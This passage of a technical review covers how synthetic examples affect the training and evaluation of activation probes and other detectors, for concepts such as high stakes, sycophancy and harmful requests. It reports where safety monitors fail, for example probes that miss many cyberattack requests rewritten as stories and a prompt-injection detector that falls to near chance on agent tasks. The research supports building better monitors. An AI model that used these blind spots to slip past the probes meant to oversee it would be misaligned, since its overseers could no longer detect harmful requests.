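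Generating more examples from a general prompt can make results worse. When Llama-3.3-70B generated the examples, the instruction-following score fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

The detailed prompt was based on how the evaluation sets had been built, so its list of kinds was exactly right. A researcher who had to guess the kinds would probably gain less. Checkervarty also tried a short prompt for each kind, with one sentence describing the situation and one describing each label. Its results were within 0.03 of the detailed prompt's on eight of the fourteen kinds, but 0.08 to 0.23 worse on four kinds where the label depended on a detail that the short prompt left out.

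Two other ways of adding variety gave mixed results. Combining small sets from all four generators raised the high-stakes score from 0.84 to 0.94, though the combined set was also four times as large. It barely improved the score for harmful replies, and on four of the six instruction-following kinds it did worse than Llama's examples alone. Checkervarty also had models write examples designed to fool the probe, then retrained the probe on them. When the kinds were described to the models, ten rounds of this raised the instruction-following score by 0.12 and the high-stakes score by 0.05, but no probe did better than the best one trained on prompted examples.

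### More kinds or more examples of each

Earlier researchers mostly recommend adding more kinds of example. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on a single dataset to distinguish true answers from false ones. It was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% accurate on eight others, barely better than guessing. Training on 41 datasets from 14 types of task raised accuracy on three unseen types of task to about 70%. Ten examples per dataset (roughly 400 in total) worked about as well as 800 per dataset (more than 30,000 in total).

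That fits Checkervarty's finding that a single kind needs only 7 to 17 examples to reach half of its gain. Ten examples of each kind may not always be enough, though. In Liu and colleagues' study, accuracy levelled off at around 70%, so poor transfer to the unseen tasks may have limited the probe before the number of examples could matter.

Checkervarty's results suggest always including every kind of example and using T to decide how many of each to generate. For high-stakes, about 80 examples spread over the four kinds came close to the best result. For instruction-following, each kind needs its own examples. If k is 1, 90% of the gain takes roughly 100 generated examples of each kind, or 600 in total. The curves for two of the four generators were still rising at 590 examples.

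A probe trained on many datasets can still fail on a new one. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports tests of probes trained on 28 of 29 datasets and evaluated on the remaining one. All five types of probe failed on several of the held-out datasets, and accuracy on one of these was below 3%. Accuracy that far below chance suggests that the scores had shifted relative to the threshold, so the probes might still have ranked positives above negatives. The researchers could not check this on 22 of the 29 datasets, because those contained only positives or only negatives.

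*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, concludes that broad generalisation requires both diverse training data and a suitable type of probe. Their probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the share of attacks that three of them missed:

| Kind of attack | Attention probe, short prompts only | Attention probe, long prompts added | Rolling-window probe, short prompts only |
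|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Conversation over several turns | 36% | 29% | 26% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 88% | 1% | 3% |
| Request altered by a known jailbreak | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Request rewritten as a story | 43% | 36% | 42% |

Adding long prompts to the training data almost eliminated the missed attacks in long prompts, but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without them. It averages the scores within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a long run of harmless code cannot dilute the signal from a short harmful request. Poor transfer from one kind of example to another can therefore result from the probe's design as well as from the concept. Checkervarty used only one way of combining token scores, so a different probe might need fewer kinds of training examples.

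None of the three probes was trained on jailbreaks or on requests rewritten as stories. They caught nearly all of the jailbreaks but missed more than a third of the stories. Leaving some kinds of example out of training therefore causes many more misses than leaving out others, even for a single concept and a single probe. These miss rates were measured at a fixed threshold, so they are not directly comparable with T.

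## Finding and filling the gap in subtle and borderline cases

A generated set may lack subtle cases as well as borderline ones. Subtle cases have a definite label that is easy to miss. For example, a cheerful message about whether insulin can wait until Monday is a subtle high-stakes case.

### How borderline cases disappear

The loss of borderline cases can begin with the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write situations in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and never asked for anything in between. The filter described earlier then removed texts from both the training and evaluation data if GPT-4o had rated their stakes 4 to 7 or had given a confidence below 8 out of 10. However, one passage of their appendix gives the confidence cut-off for the evaluation data as 6.

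One of the removed texts begins "I believe honesty must prevail; disclosing the error safeguards our integrity". Its stakes depend on the error, which the text doesn't describe. Another describes journalists carefully checking claims about an organic farming scheme. A deployed monitor would have to score messages like these, but neither the training data nor the test data contains them.

Requiring judges to agree has a similar effect, even when the prompt asks for difficult cases. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generates training data for guardrails, which are classifiers that check conversations against a rule. A generator writes a case close to the boundary of the rule. One model then defends the intended label to a panel of judges, and the method keeps the text only if every judge accepts the label.

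One rule covers users who send the same message three times. In a generated conversation, a user asks whether adding more legs to a bet raises the payout, then whether adding legs lowers it, then whether removing legs lowers it. One judge classed these as rephrasings of a single question. In the revised version, the user asks only two of the questions and then moves on to cashing out early, which makes the label safer by removing the difficult part of the example.

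A filter can also use the classifications of the model being probed. For a spam test, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) keeps only the emails that the model classifies correctly. This separates the probe's accuracy from the model's ability to recognize spam, but it also removes any email difficult enough for the model to misclassify. The paper suggests a stricter filter that would also remove emails the model classifies with little confidence.

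### What filtering gains and what it costs

The main argument for filtering is that wrong labels make a good detector look worse. If a share e of the labels in a balanced set are wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of A will have a measured AUROC of

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

If 10% of labels are wrong, a true score of 0.95 is measured as 0.86. Disputed texts are a likely source of these errors, so removing them should bring the measured score closer to the true score on the remaining texts.

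Filtering makes labels more consistent. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for finding false claims in generated text, includes a text only if GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on every claim in it. This filter removed 39% of the claims and raised agreement between human annotators from 0.797 to 0.922, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

How much that loss matters depends on the purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) estimates how often models' stated reasons don't match how they reached an answer. Its filter discards some clear questions along with the ambiguous ones. This is sensible here because an ambiguous question could make a faithful model look unfaithful, while losing a clear question only reduces coverage. A detector, however, has to score every text it receives, including the ambiguous ones.

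Suppose 1,000 real conversations include 600 with low stakes, 300 in the middle and 100 with high stakes. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% on a test set filtered to remove middle cases, we would expect six false alarms among the 600 low-stakes conversations. The 300 in the middle could add anywhere from 0 to 300 alarms, because the test set had no cases like them.

Filters can also remove more of one kind of text than another. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) drops questions about blame and responsibility when two experts disagreed on the answer. This removed 11% of the questions based on vignettes but 17% of those in a subset called Reality. The overall mix changed little, but a larger difference would make a test set less realistic.

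People sometimes disagree about labels that pass a model's filter. McKenzie and colleagues themselves rated 20 texts from each of their six evaluation datasets, with two raters per text. The two raters agreed on whether the stakes were high or low 78% of the time. For a dataset of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, many of which depend on cultural knowledge, they agreed only 58% of the time, though with so few texts the margin of error is 21 points. Filtering out the texts that GPT-4o labeled with low confidence had therefore left many that people would dispute.

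The team also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand, which exposed mistakes that clear examples would not. Their probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its rating when they deleted "emergency". Ethical wording, as in "responsible money laundering", caused the opposite error, as did placing a request for help with harassment after a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The correct label for each of these prompts is clear on a careful reading, so a generated set could include similar prompts without making its labels less reliable.

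### Evidence that generated examples are easier

Checking that generated examples are correct does not show whether they are hard enough. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. They revised their prompts repeatedly and checked 16 outputs from each promising version by hand.

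Sixteen language researchers then compared the generated and human-written items without knowing which was which. They judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, and 58% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. They also tended to prefer the generated questions, which followed the guidelines more closely.

Five language models nevertheless found the generated versions easier. These are their average scores:

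| Test | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA, accuracy | 74% | 81% |
| CondaQA, correct on all four versions of a passage | 42% | 44% |
| DROP, overlap with the correct answer (F1) | 61% | 82% |
| DROP, correct on a question and its more complex variant | 34% | 53% |

The ranking of the models also changed. Llama-3.3-70B did best on the four-version CondaQA test written by people and worst on the one written by GPT-4 Turbo. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human ones, even for comparing models. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 43 or 44 sets of passages, so smaller changes in rank mean little.

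Part of the difference in difficulty comes from how the team built the tests. The original DROP writers had to produce questions that an earlier model could not answer, but GPT-4 Turbo did not. The team also removed generated questions when no two of the three annotators gave the same answer, which probably removed some of the hardest. The DROP gap is therefore a poor estimate of how generation alone affects difficulty. The smaller CondaQA gap is a better estimate, though the same filter affected it.

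Mazza and Levi tested ten models on both human-curated and generated examples of four rules. On a rule about privacy and another about health advice, all ten models were more accurate on the generated examples, by an average of 12 to 13 percentage points. On the other two rules the results were mixed, and several models did much worse on the generated examples. Asking for boundary cases therefore did not reliably produce a test as hard as the human-curated one.

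Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, measured the difficulty of each example by recording the probability a classifier gave to its correct label after each stage of training. They counted an example as easy if this probability stayed high, hard if it stayed low, and ambiguous if it kept changing. They compared human-written data with data from six open models on four tasks.

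For sentiment and emotion, most generated sets were easier to learn than the human ones. Gemma 3 27B reproduced the human mixture of easy, hard and ambiguous examples fairly well for sentiment, but wrote no hard examples for emotion. For parsing (marking the grammatical links between words), the generated sets were much harder, probably because they contained errors. The team had to repair 28% of the links to make valid sentence structures. An example can be hard to learn because it is subtle or because its label is wrong, and this method can't distinguish the two.

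Older evidence suggests that the problem is worst for concepts that depend on interpretation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had 54 people compare ten classification tasks by how objective they were. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 3,000 texts per label for each task, and the team trained classifiers on these or on real texts and tested both on real texts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy one classifier, BERT, lost when it learned from generated texts:

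| Task | No real examples in the prompt | A few real examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four most objective tasks | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Average of the six most subjective tasks | 24.2 | 10.4 |
| Humour | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Sarcasm in news headlines | 39.1 | 25.5 |

Real texts were also more diverse than generated ones, and the difference was larger for the subjective tasks. Within most tasks, classifiers trained on generated text did better on the texts that annotators agreed about. Classifiers trained on real text showed the same tendency more weakly, so part of the effect comes from the texts themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and the losses may differ in size with current generators.

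### Checking a set against human text

A direct check is to rate the generated texts on a scale and plot the ratings beside those of human-written texts. Raters should see all the texts in random order, without knowing their source. If a language model does most of the rating, it should be a different model from the generator, and people should rate a sample too. The human-written texts must be unfiltered, or the comparison will miss the cases that the filter removed.

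It helps to rate the generated texts before any filtering as well as afterwards. Invented figures for a high-stakes set might look like this:

| Stakes rating | Human-written | Generated | Generated, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| 4–7 | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| 8–10 | 20% | 42% | 47% |

Here the generator had already left out most borderline cases before filtering, so relaxing the filter would recover only a few of them, and the prompts would need to change. The larger share of high-stakes texts in the generated set is less of a concern, because researchers often balance the two classes on purpose.

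A middle rating doesn't prove that people would disagree about a text. Everyone may agree that it deserves a 5. Measuring disagreement takes several ratings of each text. Li and colleagues used the share of annotators who chose the most common label:

agreement = votes for the most common label / all votes

If three of five people call a post sarcastic, its agreement is 0.6. Average agreement has to be compared with the level expected by chance, which depends on the number of annotators. Three people choosing between two labels by coin toss would average 0.75, and eight would average 0.64. Li and colleagues' annotators averaged 0.64 on sarcastic headlines, with nearly eight people per headline, so they agreed no more than they would have by tossing coins.

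Yet a classifier trained on real headlines from the same collection was 90% accurate. The headlines came from selected news sources, so the classifier may have learned each source's style. Either way, the labels were predictable even though agreement among people was low. The annotators may have been careless or lacked the political knowledge the headlines required.

Researchers therefore need to find out why raters disagree before calling a text borderline. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends first clarifying the instructions, the available context and the criterion each rater applied. If the disagreement remains, the text stays in the set as an ambiguous case. For high-stakes texts, for example, researchers could tell raters whether to consider harm to people outside the conversation, then ask them to rate the disputed texts again.

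### Asking for stated degrees

The simplest way to fill a gap in borderline cases is to prompt the generator for them, but a prompt that says only "write an ambiguous example" may not work. Lago and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that showed the generator easy, hard and ambiguous examples from human data and asked for more of the ambiguous kind. None of the prompts consistently changed how hard the generated examples were to learn.

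A more precise prompt describes each level of the concept. For high-stakes situations, the prompt could define level 2 as a few minutes of wasted time, level 4 as a small fine, level 6 as a damaged career and level 9 as a serious injury, then ask for one text at each level. Raters who don't know the requested levels can then rate the texts. If texts requested at level 4 mostly receive ratings of 2 or 8, the generator is still writing clear cases. The requested level should not be used as the label, because the text may not match it.

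Mazza and Levi also write precise prompts, but they specify what makes a case difficult rather than how difficult it should be. Each prompt names one aspect of the rule and a particular form of it, such as a small change of wording that reverses the meaning of a message. Training GPT-4.1 nano on the generated examples raised its accuracy on human-curated ones from 0.52 to 0.96 for the repetition rule and from 0.80 to 0.89 for health advice. This shows that the whole method produces useful training data, but not how much the boundary cases contributed.

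### Steering the generator

Researchers can also control the strength of a concept by steering the generator. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether this produces good training data for detectors. As the model writes each token, the method adds a multiple of a concept's direction v to its activation h:

h ← h + λv

A larger λ pushes the text harder towards the concept. The team tried four ways of finding v, including the difference of means, each using 128 pairs of examples. The concepts were sycophancy, toxicity, hallucination and unfaithfulness, which here means making claims that a supplied document does not support.

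They first steered two versions of the open model OLMo 2, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, at ten strengths (λ) from 0.1 to 1.0. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each response showed the concept, and a separate model scored coherence. Stronger steering generally made the concept more obvious and the text less coherent. The diversity of the responses also fell steeply as λ rose for seven of the eight combinations of concept and model, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where diversity rose.

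Variety within each response fell much less, so somebody reading a few responses might not notice the problem. Steering also mostly shortened the smaller model's responses and lengthened the larger model's, so a detector could learn to use length as a clue.

The team then tested the data by training detectors on it. They took existing training sets and replaced the positives with steered text from the smaller model, leaving the negatives unchanged. A Mistral-7B classifier learned from each set, and they tested it on real, unsteered examples. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the original positives and on positives written by a prompted model. These are the AUROCs:

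| Concept | Original positives | Prompted positives | Best steered positives | Strength λ of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.6 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 0.7 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.4 |

For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the best detectors came from moderate steering. Steering too strongly could ruin the data. With the ordinary difference of means, the AUROC for hallucination fell from 0.988 at a strength of 0.4 to 0.653 at 0.7. But the best strength varied with the concept and the method, and three of the four methods did best on hallucination at 0.9 or 1.0.

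Only 41 of the 136 steered settings beat prompting. In the main experiment, 29 of 112 did: 19 for unfaithfulness, 8 for sycophancy, 2 for hallucination and none for toxicity. The other 12 came from the 24 settings that steered a single layer, all for unfaithfulness. Results also depended on the method. For unfaithfulness, the difference of means scaled to a standard length beat prompting at all seven strengths.

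The comparison in the table favors steering, because it sets the best of at least 28 steered detectors, chosen by test score, against a single prompted one. The lead of 0.002 for hallucination is therefore not evidence that steering helps. The result for unfaithfulness is more convincing because many settings beat prompting. In all four cases, the original positives were better than either replacement.

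Detectors tended to perform worse when their training responses showed the concept more strongly. The correlation between the rated strength of the concept and the detector's AUROC was −0.57 for unfaithfulness and −0.41 for sycophancy. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the harmonic mean of success at showing the concept (S), coherence (C) and diversity (D), each scaled from 0 to 1.

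harmonic mean = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

The harmonic mean is low if any of the three scores is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. In the main experiment, the combined score was a weak predictor of AUROC. Adding diversity to the other two scores raised the correlation from −0.05 to at most 0.27 for unfaithfulness, and from 0.38 to at most 0.43 for sycophancy. The combined score worked better for single-layer steering, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. Anyone with a small set of real examples would do better to test the detectors on those.

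Steering at moderate strength doesn't guarantee borderline examples, since a weakly steered response may lack the concept. Each training set in the study also used a single strength. Combining several strengths and rating the results could produce graded examples, but the study did not test this. For the toxicity data, the team took positives from the top 40% of toxicity scores and negatives from the bottom 40%, leaving out the middle fifth.

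### Minimal pairs and negatives on the same topic

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. "I forgot my vitamins this morning. Can I wait until tomorrow?" and the same message about insulin form a minimal pair for the concept of high stakes. Almost every word is the same, so a detector can't separate them by tone, length or format and must respond to the difference between vitamins and insulin.

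Asking a model for similar texts isn't enough to keep them close if they start from different situations. McKenzie and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the two messages in each pair as similar as possible. In one published pair, one message is a plea for help with a chemical plant polluting the sea, and the other is a teacher's worry about waning interest in a composting project. They share a broad topic and an anxious tone, but "illegal" and "irreversible damage" appear in only one of them. Editing a finished text to create the second one keeps the two closer together.

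In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) controlled the form of each pair of examples by basing it on a sentence from an old book. GPT-4o imitated the sentence's structure twice, once with a concept such as ambition and once without. Given a line in which a woman speaks "with decision", it wrote a positive example about Jake, who confidently aims for a million followers, and a negative example about Sarah, who needs her followers to see something. GPT-4o then labelled every text using a different prompt, and the team kept only pairs with opposite labels. They had refined the labelling prompt until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 human-labelled texts.

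The pairs are well matched in form, but many positives may still be obvious, like Jake's. Requiring opposite labels also removes any pair in which GPT-4o gave both texts the same label. The same team's longer test texts are closer to subtle cases. Each is a 32-sentence story in which the concept appears only in the two sentences that link its three paragraphs, so a detector has to pick it out from the other 30.

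Minimal pairs need checking by hand because small edits often fail. An edit can leave the label unchanged or make the text incoherent. When Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo change which part of a sentence a negation applied to, researchers judged only 65% of its edits valid, and 61% of the human-written ones.

A set should also contain ordinary negatives on the concept's own topic, and these don't each need a matching positive. AxBench's rule for hard negatives excludes them because it requires an unrelated meaning. For the concept of high stakes, they could include a nurse asking how to format a rota, or a question about the history of poisons. The equivalent positives would be dangerous requests in calm or humorous language. Adding only the negatives could teach a detector that any medical topic is safe.

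### Keeping disputed labels as proportions

Some texts will remain disputed however carefully researchers write and rate them. Researchers can keep these texts in a separate set, so that the main score is based on clear labels and anyone can still see how a detector classifies the disputed cases. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) does this for fact-checking. A person inspected 344 suspicious examples, and the 159 that still counted as ambiguous became a dataset called GrayFacts. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) likewise releases its unresolved cases of financial misinformation as a hard subset.

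Another option is to store the share of raters who saw the concept. If three of five did, the label is q = 0.6. A probe can learn from this directly by minimising

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where p is the probability it gives to the concept. The loss is smallest when p equals q, so the probe learns to be unsure where people are divided. Five raters give only a rough value, with a standard error of about 0.22 when q is 0.6.

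AUROC can use proportions too, by counting each text partly as a positive and partly as a negative. A pair made of text i as the positive and text j as the negative receives the weight qᵢ(1 − qⱼ), and the AUROC is the share of the total weight in correctly ordered pairs. Take the six posts from the start, and suppose that three of five raters find "Well, that went about as I expected" sarcastic while all five agree on the others:

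| Treatment of the disputed post | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Removed | 1.00 |
| Counted as fully sarcastic | 0.89 |
| Counted as 60% sarcastic | 0.93 |

If several posts are disputed, even a detector that ranks every text exactly by q will score below 1, because each disputed post counts partly as a positive and partly as a negative. Researchers should therefore report this maximum score beside the detector's own.

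## Estimating how far a generated set overstates accuracy

How much a generated set overstates accuracy depends on how common the cases it lacks are in real text, and on how badly the detector does on them. If the negatives stay the same, the AUROC on a mixture of positives is the weighted average of its parts:

AUROC = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

Each w is one group's share of the positives, and each A is the AUROC for that group against the negatives. The formula follows from the definition of AUROC, because a random positive comes from the first group with probability w₁ and, if it does, scores higher than a random negative with probability A₁.

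Suppose a detector scores 0.98 on clear cases and 0.65 on borderline ones:

| Borderline share of positives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.82 |

A generated set with 10% borderline positives would give this detector 0.95. On traffic where half the positives are borderline, it would score 0.82.

A test set also overstates accuracy when it leaves out a kind of example that probes handle poorly. On three of Checkervarty's four datasets of harmful replies, probes trained on generated examples had an average AUROC of 0.94. The fourth dataset combines ordinary chatbot conversations with ones in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The probes scored 0.74 on it, which lowers the overall average to 0.89. These AUROCs were computed separately, each with its own negatives, but the arithmetic is the same.

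A researcher who knows that some kinds of positive example are missing, but has no examples of them, can still make a pessimistic estimate of the detector's AUROC. If the missing kinds make up a share m of real positives and the detector does no better than chance on them, the AUROC falls from A to (1 − m)A + 0.5m. With A at 0.98 and m at 20%, the AUROC falls to 0.88.

Missing hard negatives add to the problem. The AUROC is then an average over every pairing of a group of positives with a group of negatives, weighted by both shares. Here is an invented example:

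| | Clear negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positives | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Borderline positives | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If 10% of each class is difficult, the AUROC is 0.96. If half of the positives but only 10% of the negatives are difficult, it is 0.90. If half of each class is difficult, it is 0.81.

### Three scores to compare

The arithmetic requires scores on cases that the generated set doesn't contain, so at some point a researcher has to test on human-written text. Three scores are enough to measure the overstatement and find much of its cause:

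1. **Generated score:** train the detector on generated examples and test it on generated examples held back from training.
2. **Human score:** test the same detector on human-written text.
3. **Attainable score:** train the same type of detector on human-written text from the test's own source, and test it on the rest of that text.

The generated score minus the human score is the overstatement. It has two parts:

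generated − human = (generated − attainable) + (attainable − human)

The first bracket is the part that remains even with ideal training data, because the human-written text is harder or its labels are less reliable. The second is the part that better training data could recover. A prompted model has no training data, so only the first two scores apply to it.

The human and attainable scores should come from training sets of the same size, because the loss from using generated data may only appear in larger sets. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that classifiers trained on up to 100 examples did about equally well with generated and human-labelled data. With 400 examples, human-labelled data was ahead by up to 5% for high-resource languages and up to 10% for the others.

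### How McKenzie and colleagues generated their training set

The high-stakes study by McKenzie and colleagues is a good case to work through, because it includes both a generated test set and six outside ones. The team began by asking GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages. The results relied too much on particular words, so the team split the work into three steps:

1. **Situations.** GPT-4o wrote a high-stakes and a low-stakes situation together. Each prompt named a topic, a type of person and a type of impact, such as the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm. The lists contained more than 40 topics, 14 types of people and 17 types of impact.
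2. **Messages.** GPT-4o turned each pair of situations into a pair of messages. The prompt set the language (English, French, German or Hindi), the tone, the form and a length between about 20 and 200 words.
3. **Filtering.** The team removed ambiguous texts, as described earlier, and texts dominated by telltale words. They found these words by training a bag-of-words classifier and looking at which ones it relied on most.

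About 8,000 examples remained, 61% of them in English.

The bag-of-words classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data. The words that most strongly predicted high stakes included "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency", while those for low stakes included "minimal", "delightful" and "whiskers". "Whiskers" presumably comes from messages about pets, so the topic sometimes predicted the label too. The paper doesn't say whether the 88.9% was measured before or after filtering. Some wording that predicted the label remained after filtering, since phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes caused the probe to make errors on high-stakes messages.

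The team also trained probes on one language, length, tone or form and tested them on the others. None of these differences had a significant effect on accuracy. That is reassuring about tone and length, but every text came from the same generator and topic lists, so the test could not measure how well the probes would do on text from outside the generated set.

### Results on six outside datasets

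The table compares the generated test set with the six outside datasets. The distance column shows how much a dataset's word frequencies differ from the training set's, measured by the KL divergence Σ p log(p/q) over the 5,000 most frequent tokens. Here p is a token's frequency in the dataset and q is its frequency in the training set. The last column gives the average scores of Checkervarty's probes, which used a different model and were trained on 590 examples generated from prompts that named the kinds.

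| Dataset | Content | Mean length in tokens | Distance | AUROC, McKenzie and colleagues | AUROC, Checkervarty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated test set | Single messages | 99 | 0.02 | above 0.99 | – |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations | 276 | 1.77 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 | 1.76 | – | 0.98 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 328 | 2.50 | – | 0.96 |
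| ToolACE | AI agents using software tools | 804 | 2.11 | – | 0.82 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | 1.81 | – | – |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies | 23 | 0.82 | 0.90 | – |
| Mean of the six | | | | 0.916 | – |

McKenzie and colleagues give exact figures for only two of the datasets. The other four must average about 0.91 to produce the overall mean of 0.916. The fall from above 0.99 to 0.916 means that the share of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order rose more than eightfold, from under 1% to 8.4%.

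Language models wrote some of this text, including ToolACE and the replies in the HH-RLHF conversations. These datasets still test whether the probe works on text that GPT-4o did not write for the study.

A large difference in vocabulary from the training set shows that the text has changed, but it is a poor predictor of how far the probe's score will fall. Aya Redteaming is by far the closest to the training set in vocabulary, yet the probe did worse on it than on HH-RLHF.

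The probe's mistakes suggest that part of the loss in performance comes from kinds of example missing from the training set, which contained no tool use and no psychological harm. In ToolACE, the probe missed many cases where the stakes depend on who is using the system, such as an agent that looks up a stock price for a trading company. In the social media posts, it raised false alarms on short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?" GPT-4o wrote each short training message to fit a described situation, while a real one may not be about anything recognisable. This is a likelier explanation for the false alarms than length, which can't be the whole cause because more than a third of the training messages were very short.

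### How much better training data could recover

Checkervarty measured the attainable score on four of the six datasets by training probes on text from the datasets themselves. These probes averaged 0.98. Probes trained on generated examples averaged 0.84 to 0.90 with a general prompt, depending on the generator, and 0.93 to 0.95 when the prompt named the kinds. Better training data could therefore raise the average by 0.08 to 0.14 for the general prompt and by 0.03 to 0.06 for the prompt that named the kinds.

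The attainable score of 0.98 is close to the score above 0.99 that McKenzie and colleagues' probe reached on generated text. The comparison is rough because the models and generators differ, but it suggests that most of the overstatement comes from a mismatch between the training data and the outside text, and little from outside text being harder to classify.

If the four attainable scores average 0.981, the one for ToolACE is at least 0.92, even if the other three are perfect. Probes trained on generated examples scored only 0.82 on ToolACE, although the prompt had described AI agents using software tools. Naming a kind of example in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the generated examples will resemble real ones.

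The attainable score may be too high, because a probe trained and tested on the same source can learn features specific to that source. Changing the source lowers scores even without generated text. *Latent Undertow* tested probes for a different concept on existing datasets and found an AUROC of 0.998 on datasets used in training, but at best 0.918 on one left out. This drop is almost the same as in the high-stakes study. Some of the loss attributed to generated data would therefore probably occur with any new source.

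To isolate the effect of generation, a researcher needs a fourth score, from a detector trained on human-written text from a different source than the test. Checkervarty's transfer experiment comes close to providing this. High-stakes probes trained on one kind of real example scored 0.87 on the other kinds, while those trained on generated examples of all four kinds scored 0.93 to 0.95. For this concept, generated examples that covered the tested kinds were better training data than real examples of a different kind.

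### Why 0.916 can mean missing most cases

Despite this AUROC, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases in the outside datasets at a 1% false-positive rate, as mentioned earlier.

A simple model shows how quickly the detection rate falls as AUROC does. If the scores of positives and negatives form two bell curves of equal width, then

detection rate at 1% = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.99 gives a detection rate of 83%, and 0.916 gives 35%. Real scores don't follow the model exactly, which is why the measured rate was 43%. But a researcher who saw only the generated score would have expected the probe to catch about twice as many cases as it did.

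Even the 43% figure holds only if the threshold fits the outside data. A threshold chosen on generated negatives might give a very different false-positive rate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that thresholds do not carry over between datasets. Its probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), similar probes flagged 40 to 80% of such prompts, which include "How to kill a Python process". Both ranges come from collections that contain only hard negatives, so the rates on ordinary traffic would be lower.

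The right standard also depends on what happens after the probe flags a conversation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a larger model. A false-positive rate of 20 to 40% might be acceptable for that use, and the probe catches far more cases at that rate than at a lower one.

### Evidence that generated data can work well

These probes transferred well by most standards. They were trained on single messages averaging 99 tokens, yet their scores averaged above 0.9 across medical reports, long conversations and social media posts. They did about as well as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and far better on the outside datasets than a word-statistics classifier trained on the same generated examples. In AxBench, a word-count classifier nearly matched the probes, but both the training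 and test texts were generated. The high-stakes result is therefore stronger evidence that a probe had learned something beyond vocabulary.

The test was easier than real use in two ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training set and the outside texts, so a probe would score higher if it had learned how GPT-4o in particular labels high stakes. The labels seem reasonable, since the researchers' ratings matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and each other's only 78%. The researchers had also removed the ambiguous texts. If 30% of real positives were borderline and the probe scored 0.65 on them, the formula at the start of this section would lower 0.916 to 0.84.

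High-stakes situations may also be an unusually favourable concept, because a probe trained on one kind of example works well on the others. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a much worse case, the detection of instructions that somebody has hidden in text an AI system reads. One detector, Attention Tracker, uses examples written by GPT-4 to choose which parts of a model's attention to monitor. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on a set of single messages but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where an AI agent carries out tasks with tools. Even for one detector with one training set, the overstatement can therefore range from a few hundredths to nearly all of the AUROC above chance.

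### Whether a narrow test set changes which method wins

We expect generated tests to favour trained detectors over prompted models, because only trained detectors can learn to exploit patterns specific to the generator's text. A generated set could therefore rank methods incorrectly, which would not happen if every method lost the same amount of accuracy on human text.

The published results fit this pattern. In AxBench, where the test is generated, the best reading vector leads the prompted model by 0.013. On McKenzie and colleagues' outside datasets, prompted Llama-3.3-70B leads the probe on the same model. The probe's mean AUROC is 0.916, but the paper gives the prompted model's as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so the size of the lead is uncertain. In the lower set of figures, the probe on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B leads prompting by 0.887 to 0.877, so the result also depends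 on the size of the prompted model.

Wu and colleagues' study differs from the high-stakes one in several other ways, any of which could explain the reversal:

| | AxBench | High-stakes study |
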